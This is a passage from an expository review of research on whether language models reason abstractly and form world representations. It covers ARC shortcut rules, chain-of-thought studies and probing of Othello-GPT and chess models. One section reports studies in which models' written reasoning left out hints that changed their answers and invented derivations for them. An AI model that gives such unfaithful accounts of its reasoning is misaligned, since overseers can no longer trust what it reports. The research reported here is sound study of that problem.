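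Other cases are harder to judge. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini proposed deleting any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team counted this rule as unintended because it uses connections between cells instead of containment. But being connected to the edge is close to a mathematical definition of "outside", and it works for boxes of any size or shape. The rule would wrongly leave behind the centre of a solid three-by-three block. Still, it seems much more abstract than sorting colours by number, and both count equally towards the 27% figure.

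The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because people saw colours and so had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues concede that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work with grids of numbers, which the study didn't test. They reply that other researchers had based claims of humanlike abstraction on the number format, so the models' shortcuts in that format count against those claims. They also report preliminary signs that models rely too much on the number format in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

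People also settle on wrong rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the original ARC puzzles to 260 people, with up to three attempts each. Accuracy averaged about 90% in a supervised group and 80% online, and people who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid. This suggests that they share an inductive bias, which usually leads them to the intended rule but sometimes leads many of them to the same mistake. ARC's designers presumably share that bias, so a score for finding the intended rules partly measures how closely a solver's bias matches theirs. Recolouring or rotating a puzzle would be a fairer test of abstraction, because nobody would have to decide which rule was intended.

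The scores of late 2026 limit how much the best systems can depend on shortcuts. If intended rules succeed 96% of the time and unintended ones 55%, as they did for o3 on ConceptARC, a system that scores 91% could be using unintended rules on at most about one puzzle in nine. Those rates may not hold for ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles are harder and the systems different, and a search through many candidate programs may turn up shortcuts that succeed more often. To check, someone would have to sort the rules in the winning programs by hand, as Beger and colleagues did for the 2025 models.

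## Chain-of-thought on arithmetic and logic problems

Reasoning models did best on letter strings and grid puzzles. Researchers agree that writing a chain of thought helps, but they disagree about why. The reason affects how strongly a solved problem counts as evidence of abstraction.

In early 2022, language models mostly answered word problems directly and did badly on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out steps by changing only the prompt. (This is Jason Wei, not the Jerry Wei of the flipped labels.) The researchers wrote eight demonstrations, each with a question, the steps of a solution and the answer, and put them before every test question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about library books, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from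 17.9% to 56.9%.

Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited from chain-of-thought prompting. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained little or nothing on single-step problems.

Wei and colleagues also varied the demonstrations to find out what caused the gain in accuracy. In one version, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Accuracy in both cases was about the same as with no steps, so the gain didn't come just from extra tokens, or from demonstrations that helped the model retrieve relevant knowledge. The team also read 50 chains that had led to right answers, all from the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA, and found that only two had reached the right answer by chance.

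Demonstrations turned out to be unnecessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer. These are the results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of problems with several steps:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
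|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Question and the added sentence | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The added sentence contains nothing about arithmetic, so the ability to write useful steps must come from training. On a set of common-sense questions, which mostly don't need several steps, adding the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

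### More serial computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in one forward pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model runs another pass for each new token and can use the tokens it has already written.

A task that depends on order makes the difference clear. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses one in which five objects start in five places and then change places in pairs:

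```
Start:      A cup    B key    C ball   D ring   E coin
Swap A, C:  A ball   B key    C cup    D ring   E coin
Swap C, D:  A ball   B key    C ring   D cup    E coin
Swap B, C:  A ball   B ring   C key    D cup    E coin
Swap A, D:  A cup    B ring   C key    D ball   E coin
```

The prompt contains only the starting positions and the list of swaps. A model that immediately names the object in D has to combine all the swaps within its layers. If it writes out the positions after each swap, as above, each line depends only on the previous line and one swap. A list of 100 swaps then takes 100 easy steps, no matter how few layers the model has.

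However, PaLM solved one tracking task even without a chain of thought. In this task, Wei and colleagues asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. Only the number of flips matters, and a network can count them in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps, where n is the length of the input:

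- With no steps, they can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. This very probably excludes the swap task.
- With about log n steps, they can do at most slightly more.
- With about n steps, they can simulate any machine that has a fixed set of states and updates its state with each input. The swap task is an example, with 120 possible arrangements.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

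The claims about what transformers can't do rest partly on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The claims about what they can do require a slightly modified transformer and mean only that suitable weights exist, which training might not find. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, similarly proved that T written steps are enough to carry out any circuit with T logic gates. They also trained small transformers on such tasks. The models needed only a few layers with a chain of thought, but without one they needed a great many or failed altogether.

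He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limit directly in *Ceiling of a Task*. Their task resembles the swaps, but each step can rearrange the five objects in any of 60 ways, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Without a chain, a model with two layers could follow about 8 steps, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Four-layer models that had learned to write the running result after every step got every problem right, even with 128 steps. When the team replaced their chains with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. This also explains why Wei's dots failed, since they add tokens but carry no results forward.

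He and his colleagues then tested larger models, including Qwen3-32B, on ordinary mathematics. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and by up to 82 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference, because one of them usually already stated the answer and the model only had to find it.

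The results on mathematics are weaker evidence for the serial explanation than they look. Without a chain, Qwen3 models scored at most 3% on the 60-arrangement task, but they did equally badly on versions that a fixed number of layers can solve in principle, such as adding numbers around a 60-hour clock. So a model may fail without a chain because it never learned to do the task without one. The small models also stayed at chance when they wrote only every second result or every few results. A four-layer model has enough depth to combine two steps at once, so training must have been the obstacle.

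When the serial explanation applies, it also affects where to look for a world representation, because a model that writes out the five positions keeps part of its record of the world in the text. Its hidden states need only contain enough information to update one line, although the update rule has to work for any arrangement of any objects.

### Joining facts that seldom appear together

Chains of thought also help with questions that need very little serial computation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. Web pages about France usually mention Paris, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France describe the capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations that are common in its training data instead of one that is rare.

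In terms of probabilities, suppose that C depends on A only through B. Then

p(C | A) = Σ_B p(C | B) p(B | A).

For example, let A be heavy snow, B a closed mountain road and C late post. Suppose the training text often mentions snow together with the road, and the road together with the post, but never snow together with the post. If the road closes on 90% of snowy days, and the post is late 80% of the time when the road is closed and 10% of the time when it is open, the probability of late post on a snowy day is

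0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that has learned nothing directly about the link between snow and late post can only use how often the post is late overall. If the road is closed on one day in ten, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, which is far too low for a snowy day. A chain of thought assumes the road is either closed or open and continues from there, so a single chain gives 0.8 if closed or 0.1 if open. Averaging many chains gives about 0.73.

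Prystawski and colleagues created artificial worlds with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others, and trained small transformers on samples from them. Each sample contained only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences. For 25 pairs of strongly related variables, the team never included both variables in the same sample, then tested how well the models could predict one from the other.

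The models predicted these pairs better when they wrote values for intermediate variables first, even when they chose the variables themselves. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Writing intermediate values also made little difference when nearly all the variables appeared in every training sample, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another. For pairs that had often appeared together in training, direct predictions were almost perfect.

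So a model can reach a conclusion that isn't in its training data by recalling several things that are. Each step may be retrieval, as sceptics say, but the conclusion as a whole isn't. Besides memory, the model needs a way to choose relevant steps. In this experiment, 70% of the chains contained variables that together accounted for all the influence between the pair, compared with 34% when training had grouped unrelated variables. Larger models sometimes also supply a missing link in their hidden states without writing it down.

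The explanation fits factual questions better than arithmetic. The prompt contains all the facts about the library books, and the difficulty is in carrying out the steps.

### Imitation of form

A more sceptical explanation is that models have seen many worked solutions and reproduce their form. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested how much the content of demonstrations matters. One demonstration asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. A valid solution starts by adding 32 and 42. The invalid version started by working out how many more chocolates one sister had than the other, then continued with steps that didn't lead to the answer.

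With text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems, the results were:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steps | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in a jumbled order | 23.1% |
| Steps about something other than the question | 11.0% |

Demonstrations with invalid steps therefore kept almost three quarters of the gain, but the model did not copy their mistakes. When it answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid. Like random labels, invalid steps seem to show the model what kind of text to write, and the ability to write it correctly comes from training, as Kojima's added sentence also suggests.

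Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled the training as well. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end:

```
APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN
```

The middle string is the chain of thought and the last is the answer. The models got 100% of problems completely right when the test used the same pairs of operations as training. When training had included both operations but not that pair, they got 0.01%. In one such test, training had covered every pair except moving the first letter twice. The models' first step was always right, but their final answer almost never was. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result,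 but their written steps were always wrong.

Other small changes also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, sometimes adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with another, and inserting stray tokens into the question lowered accuracy. The pattern was similar in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and in two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning can be "a mirage" produced by patterns in the training data.

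There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion to large language models. Two operations can form only four ordered pairs, so the models practised at most three, and a network trained on so few examples of a rule is unlikely to learn it in general form. Transformers in the experiments on linear functions also handled new functions well only after sufficiently varied training. A large language model is trained on a huge variety of procedures described in words. The fine-tuned models had this training too, but fine-tuning on a few patterns can make a model's behaviour on that task narrower than its abilities. The models also learned an unseen pair from very little new data, about 0.015% of the training set.

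The study's theorem doesn't close this gap either. It bounds the error on test problems by

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where R̂_train is the error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error on one problem, 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 to 1. For problems of an entirely new kind, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error. The theorem therefore allows a model to do perfectly on new kinds of problem. Zhao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their artificial task may not capture the richness of natural language and that the training data of commercial models is unknown.

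In 2022, PaLM generalized somewhat to problems longer than its examples. Wei and colleagues showed it how to join the last letters of two words, then tested it on three and four words. It did much better with written steps than without, though not as well as it did on two words.

### Word problems with changed details

The usual way to test large models for imitation is to change details of a familiar problem that shouldn't affect its difficulty. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. The library problem would become something like this:

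```
A {building} has {s} shelves with {b} books on each.
Readers borrow {x} books and later bring back {y} of them.
How many books are on the shelves now?
```

GSM-Symbolic turned word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same. It tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the range for the new versions, often more than one standard deviation above the mean. This suggests that some of the original problems had been in the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

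The variation between versions is weaker evidence. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores are typically about 18 points apart. The spread is smaller if the model always gets some questions right, but chance alone could explain a gap of 12 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. For example, the library problem might mention that three of the shelves were new. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and they concluded that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. A model that subtracts the 3 is relying on a shortcut that usually works, because textbook problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. Pupils sometimes make the same mistake, so it seems to show a bad habit more than a complete inability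 to reason.

Newer models mostly no longer do this. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that only GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, collapsed when the prompt contained distracting material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, and some open-weight models scored zero on certain changes. The open-weight models did fairly well when only the wording changed but struggled with distorted text and problems laid out visually, so their errors may come more from misreading the problems than from faulty reasoning.

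Typos and rephrasing could still lower the accuracy of strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop among the leading systems compared. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 solved every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time when rephrased. The organisers chose this single problem as an example of a large drop. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

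### Puzzles that grow longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks.

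Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without long chains of thought. The versions without long chains did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

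Critics soon found problems with this. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. For example, six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three. The length of the required answers was another problem. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, with 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and with 15 disks (32,767 moves) practically never. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sharp fall in accuracy. This also explains why knowing the algorithm wouldn't help much, but not why the models wrote less.

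*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the same kinds of model solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves. The paper describes this test as preliminary. The result is also limited evidence of planning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules would better distinguish planning from recall. The games in ARC-AGI-3 roughly fit that description, and GPT-6 Astra's success at them in 2026 makes it hard to maintain that reasoning models in general can't plan.

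### Whether the written steps report the computation

Researchers could look for world representations by reading chains of thought if the chains reliably described how models reach their answers. They call a chain that does this *faithful*, and often test for faithfulness by putting a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers C to a question, but switches to A when the prompt mentions that a professor favours A. If its chain gives reasons for A without mentioning the professor, the chain is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer.

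The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes two well-known results of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues such as the order of multiple-choice options could change a model's answer, while its chain contained plausible reasoning that left them out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reasoning models often used hints that contained the answer and invented a derivation for it. The survey also mentions "silent error corrections". An example would be a chain for the library problem that contains 48 − 9 = 38 but still ends with 42. Part of the calculation must then have taken place in the hidden states.

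Later evidence is more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), chains tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer, but models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

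That fits the results on serial computation. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing any steps, so its chain need not contain the real reasons for its answer. On a long list of swaps, the intermediate results have to be somewhere in the text, but He and colleagues note that they need not be in a form people can read.

The most direct way to check a chain is to compare it with what happens inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the meaning of hidden states across layers and as the chain progresses, then compares it with the written text. On questions about common misconceptions, faithful and unfaithful chains differed across many layers. Like an ordinary probe, this method can detect a difference without establishing what caused the answer.

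### Proofs that nobody had found before

Mathematical proofs from 2026 rule out some of the sceptical explanations. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is in dispute, but nobody had published a proof for a model to recall. Imitating the form of a proof isn't enough, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. However, the result came from a large system of agents, which can succeed even if most individual attempts fail. The final proof also doesn't show whether the models' hidden states contained anything that corresponds to a moving fluid, or how the models chose one step over another.

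## A model trained on Othello moves

Nobody can write down the full state of the world behind an ordinary text, so it is hard to check whether a model's hidden states match it. In a board game, a short program can compute the exact state from the list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore trained a transformer on Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board in its hidden states. Andrew Ng considered this experiment a compelling demonstration of world models.

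In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (in any direction, including diagonally) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. Here, black plays at the left end of a row:

```
Before:   . W W B .
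After:    B B B B .
```

A player with no legal move passes, and a game has at most 60 moves. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each one.

### Training on lists of moves

Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' model, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Each playable square is one token, so a game is a text like "C5 C4 D3". The model gets no rules and no board. Training begins with random numbers for every token, so these numbers don't initially encode that C4 is next to C5.

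The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A second version, trained on about 112,000 games from human championships, had an error rate of 5.2%.

Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. To test further whether the model relied on memory, the team trained one on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was only 0.02%. The model could not have been recalling whole games, but it could have learned a large set of rules about small parts of the board, since the same local patterns arise after the other three openings.

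The model is less reliable when it continues its own games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports on 1,000 games that Othello-GPT generated by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of them, which corresponds to an illegal move about 0.2% of the time.

### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the hidden state. They tried linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which were small two-layer networks. These are the lowest error rates across the model's layers:

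| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves in the hidden states. The untrained network is a control for this, because its hidden states also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong. Training could still have made that record easier for a probe to use, so an intervention is a better test.

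### Editing one square

Suppose black opens with C5. The left board shows the centre after this move, and the right board is the same except that D5 is white:

```
     B C D E F              B C D E F
3    . . . . .         3    . . . . .
4    . . B W .         4    . . B W .
5    . B B B .         5    . B W B .
6    . . . . .         6    . . . . .
```

White can play:        White can play:
C4, C6, E6             B5, C4, D3, E6, F5
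```

If the model uses its representation of D5, changing only that square in the hidden states should remove C6 from the predicted moves and add B5, D3 and F5. Li and colleagues tested such changes as follows:

1. They ran the model on a partial game and took the hidden state x at the last move, in a middle layer.
2. They measured the mismatch L between the probe's reading of x and the board they wanted, and adjusted x in small steps to reduce it: x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the size of a step.
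3. They ran the next layer and repeated the edit there, and so on up to the last layer. This was necessary because each layer also draws on unedited information, which can partly restore the original square.
4. They compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the wrong moves and the missing ones.

On 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game, the model made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, and both count as errors, so an average of 0.12 means the model made a mistake in at most 6% of cases.

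Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the model's predictions for these averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The right-hand board above is an example, because black's move would have to flip a disc and none has flipped. These cases are the strongest evidence against retrieval, since no training game could have contained such a position. The board in Othello-GPT therefore counts as a world representation, because a probe can read it and the model uses it in its predictions.

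### "Mine, yours, empty"

Because their linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes' poor accuracy depended on how the discs were labelled. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with labels for black and white.

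A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is "mine" when the product m = c·t is 1. If the hidden state contains m and t, the colour is

c = m·t.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot compute this product, but a nonlinear probe can. An accuracy of 75% is about what a probe would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest, since about half the squares are occupied on average.

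Representing pieces as "mine" and "yours" makes sense, because the rules are the same for both players and this distinction is enough to find a legal move. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

Linear directions also make the intervention much simpler. To change a square to state d, which can be "mine", "yours" or "empty", they added the probe's direction for that state to the hidden state at every layer:

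x' = x + αp_d

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

They also found a direction for discs that had just flipped. Removing it for one such disc should make the model treat that disc as unflipped. This lowered the average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, from 1.69 to 0.49. So the model represents both the board and changes to it, though editing the changes works less reliably.

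Separate probes for 64 squares do not show whether the model represents "mine" in one general way or in 64 unrelated ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and builds a probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for its state. The probe Cao and colleagues trained was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for separate linear probes, and had 58% as many parameters. This suggests that the model's representations of the squares share much of their structure.

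### A readable board that the model doesn't use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a model with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read most of the board from one-layer models.

To test whether a model used this board, the team took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the model on B, then edited the hidden state so that the probe decoded the board that would have followed A. If the model used the board, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after A. The predictions did so in the 8-layer model, and even in a model with four layers and one head, but not in the one-layer models.

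So a probe can recover the board from a model even when the board has no detectable effect on the model's predictions. Edits to the last two layers of the 8-layer model also had no effect, although probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the board information in its middle layers. The contrast between the one-layer and four-layer models is clear, although the comparison averages only 50 games and a failed edit could also mean that the model stores the information in a second place.

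### The "bag of heuristics" objection

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of it. Cao and colleagues summarise one of their main findings, a neuron that responds to a move that traps discs and updates the model's board accordingly. The neuron follows roughly this rule:

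> If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

This is a crude version of the real rule. The neuron detects that B4 and C4 are occupied but not whose pieces are on them, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the board state. It also covers only these squares, and other neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

Lin's team found something similar in how the model computes legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal, and for about three quarters of them, the team found a single neuron in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the model also contains a more compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

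All of this is consistent with the model having a world representation. Some local rules compute the board state that the probes detect, and others use it to find legal moves. If the model had only direct links from moves to moves, Li's edits would not have produced the right predictions for boards that legal play can't reach. The objection is about how the model computes the board, which probes and single-square edits don't reveal.

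The architecture also makes some such method likely. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but a network with 8 layers can't carry out 60 steps in sequence, so it has to work on many parts of the board at once. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves checks one line of squares after another. It would be more general because its programmer writes the rule once and the program applies it everywhere.

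Othello-GPT seems to lack this generality. Someone who has learned to trap discs along one row can immediately do it along any other, whereas the model apparently learned the rule separately for different places. This weakens the argument from Othello to abstraction. One could test for generality by removing from the training data all games in which anyone traps discs along one edge of the board, then checking whether the model can still trap discs there. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the rules and the board, but the evidence is much better for the board than for general rules.

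The model may also sometimes predict legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often as the game goes on. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule could often be enough. But the board still matters at this stage, because edits after move 30 left 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model probably uses both methods.

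### Squares that don't matter for the next move

Training rewards only the prediction of the next move, and many squares have no effect on which moves are legal at that moment. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigated why models represent these squares at all. They identified two indirect reasons:

- Attention heads at later moves can read the hidden state at the current move, so information that is useless now may help later predictions. The team calls this *pre-caching*.
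- The network uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to track a square where that matters, it also tends to track it where it doesn't. They call this *circuit sharing*.

They trained a model twice in exactly the same way. During the second run, they measured how each source of training signal pushed the model towards its final representation of the board. For irrelevant squares, the direct signal from the next move had no clear effect, while both indirect signals helped. Probes were also less accurate on irrelevant squares than on relevant ones, especially in deep layers.

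This helps explain why Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 that the board representation is fragile, particularly when different boards allow the same next moves. The model represents the world best where doing so affects the next prediction, so a test of legal next moves alone tends to overestimate how complete the representation is.

### Other models, and two games at once

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of more than 20 million random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%, but the rate rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

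They also compared hidden states between models and found that these were often very similar after a suitable transformation, with scores from about 69% to 97%. Their claim that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes seems doubtful. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and with that many random games they still made illegal moves 27–38% of the time. Two models could also resemble each other because both keep a record of the moves. Without interventions, the comparison doesn't show that either model uses a representation of the board.

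Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide better evidence by training single models on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a move deletes the trapped discs, and the rule for legal moves is also different. Editing a board from one of these variants with the probe for ordinary Othello worked almost as well as using the variant's own probe. The model therefore seems to use much the same representation of the board for both games.

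Some sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and the first variant but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the model's choice between the two sets of rules to a few components in its fourth and fifth layers. They measured how the model divided its probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Ordinary Othello's share was 48% before any edit, rose to 68% when they steered the components towards ordinary Othello, and fell to 1% when they steered them towards the variant.

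In a third experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares shuffled. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a rotation. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. When the team gave the model an ordinary game and rotated its hidden states partway through, the model predicted the right moves for the shuffled version almost perfectly. So the structure of the representation depends on the game rather than the names of the squares. The representation might still consist of two copies of the same local rules, one for each set of names, since a rotation could relate those as well.

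### Chess

Nanda's method had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games, which raised the question of whether world representations form only with huge amounts of random data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. Karvonen was also one of the four people behind the "bag of heuristics" objection. The models read each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time.

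The larger of two models, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states each square was in with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the hidden states, leaving the text unchanged. Without the edit, 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, and the illegal moves were typically attempts to move it. With the edit, 92% of moves were legal. The edit also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

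The chess models also represent the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 70% for an untrained network. Karvonen then calculated a direction for skill and added it to the hidden states. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 17% to 43%. A likely explanation is that the random opening had led the model to represent the players as weak and predict weak moves. Inferring skill is more like reading ordinary text than tracking the board is, because a reader also has to infer facts about the writer that the text doesn't state.

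### From one game to language

These experiments refute the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics. They are much weaker evidence that language models in general have world representations, since Othello-GPT was trained on game moves rather than text. The experiments alone therefore don't establish Ng's conclusion about language models.

Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the board completely, while a story leaves out most of its world. In random games, the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so the model has little else to learn. The next word of a text depends on grammar, style and the writer's purpose as well as the situation described, and a model can often predict it well without tracking where everything is.

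The amount of data matters too. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion moves, all about one tiny world. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained from scratch on 2 million random games still made illegal moves 8–16% of the time. Ordinary text describes few situations in that many examples, so a language model would have to apply what it learned about one situation to others, and rules tied to particular squares can't transfer that way.

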